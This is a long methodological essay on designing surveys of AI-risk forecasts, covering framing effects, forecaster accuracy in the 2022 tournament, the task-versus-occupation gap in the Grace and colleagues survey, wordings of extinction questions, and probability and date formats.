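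Counting reversals also misses smaller changes. Andow answers this defence in *Reliable but not home free?* by arguing that framing affects how strong an intuition is, even when the intuition itself stays the same. This matters a lot for probabilities. Someone whose estimate of catastrophe drops from 10% to 2% still thinks it unlikely, but the estimate has fallen by a factor of five.

Even if Demaree-Cotton's figure is right, it is more reassuring about individual respondents than about published results. In the 2012 study, question order moved philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect from 62% to 46%. By her measure, 84% of them were unaffected, yet a journalist would have reported that most philosophers accept the doctrine under one order and that most don't under the other.

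Schwitzgebel adds that even a 20% chance of instability is worrying when an argument depends on several judgments in a row. If five judgments each have an independent 80% chance of being stable, the chance that all five are stable is only 33%. A forecast that multiplies the probabilities of five steps towards catastrophe could have the same problem.

### When experience improves judgment

Experience improves judgment most reliably when people practise the same kind of task many times and find out quickly and accurately how they did. A pilot who drifts off course usually finds out within minutes. People who get no such feedback can work for decades without discovering which of their judgments were wrong.

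AI researchers get plenty of feedback on technical questions, such as whether a change to a model raised its score, but much less on forecasts. Few write down probabilities for where the field will be in two years and then check them. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged for forecasters to do this and reports the results in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023). In the first year, the forecasters badly underestimated progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, as had the experts he talked to. He then registered his own forecasts.

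*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often things happened. Superforecasters were still underestimating progress. This would fit with researchers being able to learn to forecast once they get feedback, but the evidence is thin because there were only four benchmarks and one of the best-calibrated forecasters was Steinhardt himself.

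Superforecasters have had much more practice at forecasting, with scores to learn from, but mostly on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Their skill may not carry over to a technology that is changing unusually fast, or to events a century away.

People who study theories of consciousness can explain what a theory implies about a particular system and which objections it faces. Colleagues may correct them if they get the implications wrong, but they have never been able to check their judgments against a result showing whether a machine had experiences. *Futures with Digital Minds* scored its experts on how well they predicted the median answer of their own group, which is a useful skill, although the whole group could be wrong. On the timing question, the experts in philosophy, science and social science predicted 33%, close to the actual median of 35%. The AI experts predicted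 32%, but their group's median was 50%.

No AI researcher, forecaster or member of the public has had feedback on forecasts of human extinction. Experience with related questions might still help, but that needs evidence.

### What the 2022 tournament found

The best evidence on this comes from the 2022 tournament of 169 superforecasters and specialists that Karger and colleagues described. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The organisers summarise the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025).

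Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate overall in the tournament. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was well within chance. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, so the overall tie is weak evidence about who does better when things change quickly.

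AI did change quickly, and both groups underestimated it. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
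| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were clearly less wrong, which is some reason to prefer them for questions about AI capabilities. I would not put too much weight on this, because all four results depended on how fast language models improved and are therefore closer to one test than to four.

Another possible explanation is that specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own fields, and in AI they happened to be closer to the truth. On the climate questions, too, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, but progress was slower than either group forecast. In 2024, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among the superforecasters and 0.60 million among the experts.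 Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts.

The tournament also compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of various long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. If the most accurate participants had given much higher or lower probabilities of catastrophe than the others, that would have been a reason to move towards their view. So far, the scores are little help in deciding whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

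### Accuracy and resistance to framing

A good forecasting record doesn't show that a person resists framing. Tournament participants normally all answer the same version of a question, so their scores don't show how they would have answered a different version. Resistance to framing doesn't show that a forecast is accurate either, since someone can give the same wrong answer to every version.

Averaging reduces errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that the wording causes in everyone. In the tournament, the median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation, because people's separate errors partly cancel. Suppose 100 forecasters each miss by about 10 percentage points, in unrelated directions. Their mean will typically miss by about one point (10 divided by the square root of 100). If the wording also pushes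 everyone's answer up by five points, the mean will be about five points too high, and adding another thousand forecasters won't fix it.

Skill with numbers doesn't seem to protect people from framing either. Reyna and colleagues tested 648 students and 259 certified public accountants averaging 11 years' experience. The instructions stressed that every number was exact, which should have stopped people from reading "200" as "at least 200" in the disease problem. The share choosing the gamble still rose by 36 percentage points among accountants and 35 among students when the wording changed from gains to losses. The accountants had no special protection on the business problem, which was closer to their work.

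Students who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test showed *larger* framing effects. The gap between the gain and loss framings was 19 points for students who got none of the test's three questions right and 44 points for those who got all three right. The accountants showed no such steady pattern.

For *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* (2014), Reyna and three colleagues gave 30 risky choices, worded as gains and as losses, to US intelligence agents, college students and adults who had finished college. The agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their decisions. The study included only 36 agents, all from one federal agency, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Intelligence Agents May Be Prone to Irrational Decision Making*, so the result may not apply to analysts in general. But it is hard to reconcile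 with the idea that professional experience of risk makes people immune to framing.

Reyna and colleagues explain both results with *fuzzy-trace theory*. On this theory, people take in both the exact numbers and the gist of a problem, but mostly decide by the gist. In the "saved" version of the disease problem, the gist is a choice between saving some people and perhaps saving none, so the sure program looks better. In the "die" version, the choice is between some people dying and perhaps nobody dying, so the gamble looks better. The theory also holds that people rely more on gist as they gain experience. This often helps experts decide quickly and well, but it can mislead them when two wordings of the same numbers have different gists.

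If the theory is right, hiring people who are better at arithmetic won't remove framing effects from a survey. But the experiments involved choices between gambles, so framing may not shift an AI researcher's estimate of the probability of extinction by a similar amount.

### Which group to ask

For questions about what AI systems will be able to do in the next year or two, I would ask AI researchers and superforecasters, report the two medians separately, and give somewhat more weight to the researchers. We will know the answers soon enough to check whether that weighting was right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with a running record of which kinds of forecaster do best. It would be better to weight the groups by such a record than by their job titles.

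Neither AI researchers nor superforecasters should be the only people asked about extinction. The researchers know more about how the systems work, and superforecasters have more practice turning evidence into probabilities, but a catastrophe would also depend on how governments, companies and armies behaved. It helps to split the question up. AI researchers can estimate when a particular capability will arrive, specialists in security or politics can estimate how institutions would respond, and superforecasters can estimate the probability of the whole sequence. If the groups still disagree, a single average would hide that from readers.

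Questions about AI minds can be divided in a similar way. People who study consciousness are best placed to say what a given theory requires, and AI researchers are best placed to say whether a given system meets those requirements. Their expertise doesn't establish which theory is true. A survey can still ask both groups how likely it is overall that a system has experiences, but it should present the answers as informed opinion and not imply that either group has a record of getting such questions right.

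The public did poorly in the tournament's comparison, so a public poll is a bad way to estimate the probability of catastrophe. A poll is still the right way to find out what the public believes, how much risk people would accept, or how they would want to treat a machine that seemed to have feelings, because experts can't answer those questions for everyone else.

All of these groups, including those with the best records, should get randomised versions of the questions, because none of the evidence about accuracy shows how much a new wording would change their answers. Each group should also get the same versions in the same proportions. If every researcher reads one wording and every member of the public reads another, nobody can tell from the survey whether a gap between their answers comes from their knowledge or the wording.

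## Defining the event to be forecast

Survey designers have to specify exactly which event respondents should forecast, because quite different events often go by the same name in public discussion of AI risk. The headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, is about extinction, but the article quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". People could lose control of AI for good and still survive, so someone might reasonably give the two events very different probabilities. If a questionnaire doesn't specify the event, some respondents will forecast extinction and others loss of control.

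The survey by Grace and colleagues is the best evidence of how much the choice of definition matters, because it gave different definitions to random subsets of one large sample.

### How the survey worked

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, ran the survey in October 2023, and the final paper came out in October 2025. Grace and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They had 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses (15%). They offered each person $50 because a pilot had shown that payment raised the response rate substantially. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people's views on risk wouldn't affect whether they took part.

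Some kinds of researcher were still less likely to answer. For example, people working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. This could make the survey's overall figures unrepresentative, but it can't explain differences in answers between versions of a question, because the software assigned the versions at random to people who had already opened the survey. Differences in who dropped out are unlikely to explain them either, since 95% of respondents finished.

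To keep the survey short, the researchers gave most questions to only part of the sample. They analysed answers from 1,714 people about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and from 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL). Later, each respondent got one of three questions about human extinction.

The dates these researchers gave are now useful mainly as evidence about wording, because AI has advanced greatly since 2023 and expectations have changed with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a panel questioned in April and May 2026 expected more impact from AI than it had nine months earlier. AI Impacts has also run its own survey again. Katja Grace, who leads it, wrote in the organization's *FAQ* of October 2025 that the 2024 results were "coming soon", but the AI Impacts blog does not list them.

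### Every task and every occupation

The survey defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It defined FAOL as the point when, for any occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better ...". Both definitions included instructions to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

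Taken literally, these definitions imply that FAOL can't come later than HLMI. The FAOL definition counts an occupation as a "task", so machines that beat people at every task would also beat them at every occupation. FAOL also seems slightly easier to reach, since it only requires that the machines *could* be built. Yet the forecast year for a 50% chance was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 waves, so it is very unlikely to be a fluke.

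The way the researchers combined the answers doesn't explain the gap either. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The even-odds date for FAOL, 2116, relies partly on extrapolation, because half the respondents gave probabilities only for fixed dates, none more than 50 years away. But the gap also appears much closer to the present, with a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037. Counting from 2023, FAOL is between three and four times as far off as HLMI at both the 10% point (14 years against 4) and the even-odds point (93 years against 24).

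Only the HLMI question ruled out a major disruption to science, so a respondent who feared war or economic collapse could give FAOL a later date without thinking it harder to achieve.

The HLMI forecast is 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, which implies roughly 30% by 2037. The FAOL forecast for 2037 is 10%, a third as high. For the assumption to explain that whole difference, respondents would have had to see about a two-thirds chance that some disaster would block full automation within fourteen years. Few AI researchers can have been that pessimistic, so the assumption may explain part of the gap but probably not most of it.

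Respondents may think of a task as something narrow and well specified, such as translating a page, and of an occupation as a whole job with vague duties and responsibility for the result. Grace and colleagues suggest in their preprint, from their experience testing the questions, that some people may also have read FAOL as the date when employers would *adopt* the machines, despite being told not to.

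Other forecasts in the survey support the idea that "task" and "occupation" brought different things to mind. Respondents expected machines to be able to replace surgeons, and AI researchers, later than the HLMI group expected machines to outperform people at every task. Surgery is presumably a task or a set of tasks, so the HLMI group can't have been thinking of literally every task. The forecasts for surgeons also suggest that people give later dates when they picture a whole job, even if the question is about only one occupation. Some people may have pictured physical work only when they read "occupation", but this probably explains only a small part of the gap between the task and occupation forecasts, because respondents expected a machine to be able to wire a new house within about 17 years.

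Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when four occupations would be automated. They also had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimate a date for that too. This strongly encouraged them to consider the hardest occupation, which is relevant because machines can do all occupations only when they can do the hardest one. The HLMI question came with no similar request to think of the hardest task.

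Such a hint could change people's answers a lot. Suppose there are ten hard tasks, and machines have a 90% chance of mastering each by some date, independently of the others. The chance that they master all ten is only about 35%. Someone who imagines a typical hard task might answer 90%, while someone who thinks through the list should answer closer to 35%.

The changes between the 2022 and 2023 waves fit this explanation. Among respondents who gave dates for fixed probabilities, the average forecast, excluding the most extreme answers, moved closer by about 32 years for the last occupation, about 38 for FAOL, and only about 12 for HLMI. People may therefore have answered the FAOL question by thinking of the last job to be automated. But the estimates are imprecise, and the true change for FAOL could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 62 years.

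Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. Most likely, it seems to come from respondents both picturing a whole job and being prompted to think about the hardest one. Even if that makes the gap a framing effect, the later date might still be the more carefully considered one.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A researcher could test these explanations together, with eight versions of a single question. The versions would combine three choices:

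- The question asks about "every task" or "every occupation".
- It includes the assumption that science continues undisrupted, or leaves it out.
- It follows the questions about particular occupations, including the last one to go, or comes first.

Each respondent would get one of the eight versions at random. To measure the effect of the noun, the researcher would compare everyone who read "task" with everyone who read "occupation". The assumption would appear for half of each group, as would the earlier questions, so neither could explain a difference between the groups. The researcher could use the same answers for the other two comparisons. With about 2,490 answers, as in the 2023 survey, each comparison would have more than 1,200 people on either side.

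The design would also show whether the features interact. For example, thinking about surgeons might lead people to forecast later dates for "every occupation" but not for "every task". Three separate experiments, each changing one feature, could miss that.

Researchers need to test separately whether respondents' interpretations affect their forecasts. They could add a sentence such as "Include physical work" to the question for a random half of the sample and see whether the forecasts change. This would be better than asking people afterwards whether they had included physical work, because those who had might differ from the others in many ways.

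All versions should offer the same dates. In the 2023 survey, the fixed-dates form of the HLMI question stopped at 40 years, while the other questions went up to 50. Grace and colleagues explain that this was a mistake in an earlier wave, which they retained to keep the results comparable.

### Three questions about extinction

All three extinction questions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They named different causes or time limits:

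| Cause | Time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances" | Next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The question about control got the highest answers, although it describes a narrower event than the question about AI advances with no time limit. If people die out because they failed to control advanced AI, then AI advances have caused their extinction. But AI advances could also cause it in other ways, such as by helping someone design a virus. So the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one.

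Because each person saw only one of the questions, this doesn't show that any individual was incoherent. But people were assigned to the groups at random. If they were reporting settled probabilities, the group asked about control should have given answers no higher than the group asked about AI advances in general, apart from chance differences.

Rounding could explain why the median doubled. People asked for a small probability tend to write 1%, 5% or 10%, and rarely 7%. Suppose that of 100 people, 53 answer 5% or less and 47 answer 10% or more. The median is 5%. If four people move from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%. In the actual groups, 47% and 51% answered 10% or more. With this many respondents, chance alone would produce a gap of about five points or more one time in twenty.

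(The final paper describes these percentages in one place as people who gave *more* than 10%. That must be a slip. If 51% had given more than 10%, the median would have been above 10%.)

But rounding and luck don't seem to fully explain the difference, because the question about control also had a higher mean, by 3.2 points. Chance would produce a gap of more than about 2.3 points only one time in twenty. The 2022 wave, with about 150 people per question, had a similar gap, 20.5% against 15.7%.

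One possible reason is that naming a mechanism makes a catastrophe easier to imagine. In the *conjunction fallacy*, people rate a detailed story as more likely than a broader description that includes it. The grammar may also have led some respondents to think the question asked how likely extinction would be *if* people were unable to control AI, and they could coherently give that a higher probability. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

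Adding the time limit lowered the mean and the share of people giving at least 10%, as it should, but the median stayed at 5%. The unchanged median could be reasonable if people expect almost all of the danger to come in the next hundred years. Or many people who write 5% may mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about" and would write it for almost any period.

Every respondent also answered a broader question, in which they had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, which is surprisingly low compared with the 16.2% for AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment. The category could include other disasters, and respondents had to assume HLMI would arrive, both of which should have raised the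 figure. Respondents may have given less to extinction because they had to leave room for the other four outcomes.

AI Impacts argues that the typical researcher gives at least a 5% chance to something like extinction, and that this finding is robust because all four questions had medians of 5% or 10%. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so the finding doesn't depend on people who were already worried. This is good evidence against the claim that hardly any AI researchers take the risk seriously, but much weaker evidence that their probability is 5% rather than 3% or 8%, because rounding hides differences of that size.

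All three extinction questions also combine extinction with disempowerment, so comparing them can't show how that combination affects the answers. A respondent who gives extinction a 1% chance and permanent disempowerment a 9% chance should answer 10%, which a newspaper may then report as a 10% chance of extinction. Readers can't work out from the published answers how much of the probability was for extinction itself.

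### Changes that made little difference

Some changes to a definition seem to have little effect. Adding an example about bias to Grace and colleagues' definition of AI safety research shifted the average answer by only 0.03 standard deviations. With 1,329 respondents, the survey would probably have detected even a small difference of 0.15 standard deviations. But the definition already included four examples, so a fifth was unlikely to change many people's idea of what AI safety research is. Adding it to a definition with no examples would have been a stronger test.

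An online survey of 395 people in the United States, run in July 2018, compared two ways of describing human extinction from any cause. Some respondents estimated the chance that humans would "go extinct" within 50, 100 and 500 years, and others estimated the chance that humans would "be wiped out" in the same periods. The answers didn't differ significantly, although "wiped out" sounds more violent and hints at an attacker, which might have raised the estimates. Across both groups, the median estimates were 1%, 5% and 20%.

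That survey could easily have missed a modest effect. Answers to the 50-year question averaged 8% but varied widely, so a difference of less than about 3 points between the wordings would probably have looked like chance. Rounding was a problem here too. About a third of people answered exactly 0% and another fifth answered 1%, while only 5% gave anything in between. If one wording made extinction seem half as likely to someone who had 1% in mind, they might well have written 1% anyway.

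Still, the contrast with HLMI and FAOL is large. "Go extinct" and "be wiped out" both make people think of a world without humans. "Every task" and "every occupation" may be logically equivalent, but they seem to make people think of different kinds of work. Before testing a pair of wordings, it helps to ask a few people what they imagine when they read each one, because if the descriptions differ, the forecasts probably will too.

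### Writing the definition

A good definition lets people who disagreed about a forecast agree afterwards on whether the event happened. Grace and colleagues came close to this in their questions about individual tasks, where they called a task feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year". A definition of full automation could use the same test, and should also say whether physical work counts. If it requires machines to be able to do every occupation, a single occupation that is hard to automate can delay the date by decades. It would be safer to ask when machines could do 99% of the occupations in a published list.

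Extinction and disempowerment need separate questions. Extinction is easy to define, but "severe disempowerment" could mean anything from slavery to a comfortable life under machines that people can't remove from power. A comparison can help specify how bad the outcome has to be. Grace and colleagues mention a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers that asked about a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". But it asked only whether such a catastrophe was *plausible*, so the 36% who agreed could include both people who think the chance is 1% and people who think it is 50%.

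The question should define the *cause* clearly enough to show whether it includes people using AI as a weapon, accidents, and wars in which AI was only one of several causes. A designer who is mainly interested in loss of control can ask for the total probability of extinction from AI and then ask what share of that total comes from loss of control, so that respondents can't give the part a higher probability than the whole.

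A *deadline* should be a calendar date. "Within the next 100 years" covers a different period each time someone repeats the survey, and "in the long run" has no end date. Randomly assigning respondents a deadline of 2050 or 2100 would also show whether they were paying attention to the date.

Researchers should keep any *conditions* the same in every version they want to compare, and state them next to the published figure. Suppose a respondent gives a 60% chance that HLMI will exist by 2100, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. The chance of both is 6%, and a headline that reports only the 10% leaves out the condition. If a survey asks for both numbers, readers can calculate the combined chance.

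A question about extinction that follows these rules might read: "What is the probability that no human beings will be alive on 31 December 2100, mainly because of something an AI system did or something people did with one? Do not assume that anyone will build any particular kind of AI." This is longer than the questions in the 2023 survey, and people would still disagree about what "mainly" covers, but respondents could no longer answer about disempowerment instead of extinction.

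Improving a definition makes a survey harder to compare with its earlier waves, because a change in the answers might come from the new wording. AI Impacts has kept most of its questions the same for this reason, and the trend in its results is easier to trust than any one date. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for HLMI and FAOL both became much earlier, though they remained decades apart. To correct a question without losing the trend, researchers can give the old version to a random half of the next sample and the new version to the other half, as Grace and colleagues did with their definition of AI safety research.

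## Choosing a format for probabilities and dates

Respondents can state a forecast as a percentage, a chance of one in some number, a year, or a word such as "unlikely". Even when they know exactly which event to forecast, they often give very different answers in different formats, though one format is easy to convert into another on paper.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When it asked for percentages, the median answer was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The tournament's specialists gave similar medians of 6% and 3%.

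In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". This time the medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

The estimate for extinction fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The estimate for extinction from AI fell from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. Both drops are nearly six orders of magnitude, and Grace and colleagues cite the result as an extreme case of a framing effect. By the median answer, extinction from AI was about 6,000 times as likely as death by lightning in the percentage format, but a hundredth as likely in the follow-up.

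The ratio between the two risks hardly changed. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes in one format and half in the other. People may have had a fairly steady idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but very little idea of how large any of them is.

The format and the examples changed together, so the study can't show which mattered. The examples could have caused *anchoring*, in which a number people have already seen pulls their answers toward it. Both medians were slightly lower than the 1 in 10 million given for a newborn becoming president, as if many people had decided that extinction was less likely than anything on the list. But the percentage format may have raised answers. Many people treat 1% as the smallest possible percentage, and anyone who meant 1 in 30 million would have had to write 0.0000033%.

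Research on how people *read* risks suggests that the format plays some part. Pighin and colleagues (2011), in *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, found that 1 in 200 seems bigger and more alarming than 5 in 1,000, though the two are equal. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, perceived risk was about 30 percentage points higher when the same risk was given as "1 in x" rather than as a percentage. If 1 in 1,000 sounds worse than 0.1%, a person who wants to convey "very unlikely" as "1 in x" will choose a larger x, and so state a lower probability.

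That is the right direction, but it seems unlikely to explain a factor of 600,000. In the COVID-19 experiments, the difference also seemed to shrink as risks got smaller. When people supply the number themselves, changing the format can have modest effects. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, people sometimes gave lower estimates when they answered in frequencies, such as the number of slopes out of 100, than when they answered in percentages.

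*Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (Persoskie and Downs, 2015) is the closest test of format against examples. In three experiments, people estimated the likelihood of various hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000", and some of them saw the likelihoods of other risks for comparison. The scale strongly affected the estimates, and seeing the comparisons did not weaken this effect. The comparisons mainly reduced gross overestimates of rare events.

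So the format and the examples probably both contributed to the institute's result, though we can't tell from these experiments how much each did. The experiments also didn't include percentages, and a hazard with a known death rate is easier to place on a list of comparisons than human extinction, which has never happened.

### How to separate the format from the examples

A researcher could randomly divide a new sample into six equal groups, each of which would see a different version of the question. Half the respondents would answer in percentages and half in the 1-in-X format. Within each half, a third would see no examples and a third would see only fairly common events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (about 1 in 100). The rest would see a list that also included rarer events, such as lightning and the newborn president. The examples would use the same format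 as the answer, so lightning would appear as 0.0003% or as 1 in 300,000.

Comparing the groups that saw no examples would isolate the effect of the format. If people who saw the rare events in percentages also gave tiny answers, the examples alone would be enough to produce the drop. The list of common events would show whether any comparison lowers estimates or only one with something very rare.

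The new sample also matters because, in its study, the institute always asked the 1-in-X question later, of people who had already answered in percentages. Answers to such questions vary by several orders of magnitude from person to person, but a gap of nearly six orders would be obvious with 100 people per version.

### Whether specialists would change their answers as much

A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, said the size of the effect had surprised the staff. The employee thought the effect would probably be smaller among tournament participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities.

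This is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still matter a lot. Another commenter imagined superforecasters' estimates falling by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four. The superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI would then drop from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' from 3% to about 1 in 330,000, so most of the disagreement between the groups would disappear.

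For superforecasters, the tournament's data give the employee's view some support. Leaving out zeros, their answers on extinction from AI by 2100 spanned about eleven orders of magnitude, so the percentage format evidently didn't stop them from writing tiny numbers. Nearly all of the 29 AI experts gave at least 1 in 1,000. They may have believed that, or the format may have partly shaped their answers.

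Grace and colleagues think a similar effect might apply to the AI researchers in their survey, though they expect quantitative training to reduce it. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave *higher* chances of extremely bad outcomes. This is weak reassurance, because people who already believe AI is dangerous have more reason to think about the risks.

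No test of the two formats on AI researchers or superforecasters seems to have appeared since. But the institute planned to study very small probabilities, as Morris (2023) describes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (XPT is the 2022 tournament). One idea was to give people a comparison, such as the risk of a lightning strike, and ask only whether their own estimate was higher or lower. Another was to have forecasters judge rare events in simulated worlds. Researchers would know the true probabilities in those worlds, so they could tell which format produces more accurate estimates, which they couldn't do with the graduates' survey.

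### Asking for a year or for a probability

Survey designers can ask about the timing of an event in two ways. In the *fixed-years format*, respondents see a date and give the probability that the event will happen by then. In the *fixed-probabilities format*, they see a probability and give the year by which the event has that probability of happening.

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to one of these formats for the whole survey. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the fixed-probabilities group named the years by which they would give it a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Their combined forecast reached 50% in 17 years, compared with 34 years for the fixed-years group. The fixed-years format had also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

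The published date of 2047 combines the two groups. It would have been about 2040 if everyone had answered in the fixed-probabilities format, and about 2057 if everyone had answered in the fixed-years format. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, though the shift received much more attention. The shift is still informative because both surveys used an even mix of formats. Even the fixed-years date from 2023 was sooner than the combined forecast from 2022, which was 37 years away.

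The fixed-probabilities format may pull dates forward because it seems to imply that the event will happen. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI will never arrive can't truthfully name a year by which its arrival is 90% likely, though they might give a very distant one. In the fixed-years format, the same person can write low probabilities. Some people may also be reluctant to write 50% beside a date only 20 years away because it looks like a bold prediction, even if they would have named a similar date when asked for the year by which the chance reaches 50%. The survey didn't test either explanation.

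Dreksler and colleagues compared the same two formats in their 2024 survey about subjective experience in AI, and the fitted medians did not differ significantly. The survey could have missed a moderate difference, though, because it had 582 researchers to divide between the formats, while about 1,700 people answered the HLMI question. With a third as many people, the margin of error is about 1.7 times as wide if answers vary as much.

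The instructions might also have helped. Before the fixed-date questions, Dreksler and colleagues explained in words what percentages mean. For example, 50% meant that the event was "equally likely as unlikely", and 0% meant that it was certain never to occur. They did not randomise this explanation, so we can't tell whether it made a difference.

### How three answers become one curve

Grace and colleagues turned each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities into a curve using the *gamma distribution*, a family of curves that start at 0% today and rise towards 100%. One number controls the curve's shape, and another stretches it over a longer or shorter time.

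Suppose there are only two respondents, Anna and Ben. Anna answers in the fixed-probabilities format and gives a 10% chance within 1.5 years, 50% within 10 years and 90% within 33 years. Ben answers in the fixed-years format and gives a 7% chance within 10 years, 13% within 20 and 24% within 40.

The simplest gamma curve fits both of them almost perfectly. The probability that the event has happened after t years is 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the number of years to even odds. In other words, the chance that the event still hasn't happened halves every m years. For Anna m is 10, and for Ben it is 100. The combined forecast is the average of the two curves:

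| Years from now | Anna | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 7% | 28% |
| 20 | 75% | 13% | 44% |
| 26 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 40 | 94% | 24% | 59% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 50% | 75% |

The average reaches 50% after 26 years, although the midpoint between their own dates is 55 years. Anna thinks the event will very probably happen within 26 years and Ben thinks it very probably won't, but the combined forecast looks like the view of one moderately uncertain person. Publishing some of the individual curves next to the average, as Grace and colleagues do, shows readers such disagreement.

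Fitting a curve can also produce a date that the respondent's answers don't support. Ben gave no probability for any time after 40 years, so his 50% at 100 years comes entirely from the formula. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will never happen could have given 7%, 13% and 22%, which are almost the same as Ben's answers. That person's probability never rises above 50%, but a gamma curve always climbs towards 100%, so the fitted curve would still pass 50% after about a century.

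A curve with only two adjustable numbers can't fit every set of three answers exactly. If someone gives 10% for 5 years, 50% for 10 years and 90% for 200 years, the curve must miss at least one of those answers, perhaps by a lot.

These problems probably don't explain the gap between 17 and 34 years for HLMI. The fixed-years group gave probabilities for dates both earlier and later than 34 years from now, so the curves mostly connected answers that people had given.

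But dates can make a small disagreement look large. Anna's curve takes about 3 years to go from 50% to 60%, and Ben's takes 32. If a format lowers everybody's probabilities by ten points, the date at which they reach 50% will move only a little for people who expect the event soon, but by decades for those who think it is far off. The difference between formats is therefore worth reporting in probabilities as well as in years.

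### Which format is more reliable

Researchers have compared similar formats on questions with known answers. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) asked 1,147 people recruited online to forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble on a given day. In the probability format, people divided 100% among five ranges of values. In the *quantile* format, they gave the value they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of not exceeding, then did the same for 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. The quantile format resembles the fixed-probabilities format, except that people give values such as exchange rates instead of years.

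The quantile format made it much easier to tell good forecasters from bad ones. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first survey and in the last was 0.58 for quantile forecasts and 0.26 for probability forecasts. Early accuracy therefore accounted for about 34% of the variation in later accuracy with quantile forecasts and 7% with probability forecasts.

Some of this advantage may come from the scoring, because Zhu and colleagues had to use a different accuracy score for each format. In their simulations, the scores for probability forecasts bunched together when the outcome was close to what people expected, which makes forecasters hard to tell apart. The quantile format also confused some people, who should have given five steadily rising numbers but gave them in reverse order or gave numbers that rose and then fell.

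This is a reason to use fixed probabilities in AI surveys when the aim is to find skilled forecasters. It doesn't make 17 years more believable than 34, because a format can rank people consistently and still shift all their answers in the same direction.

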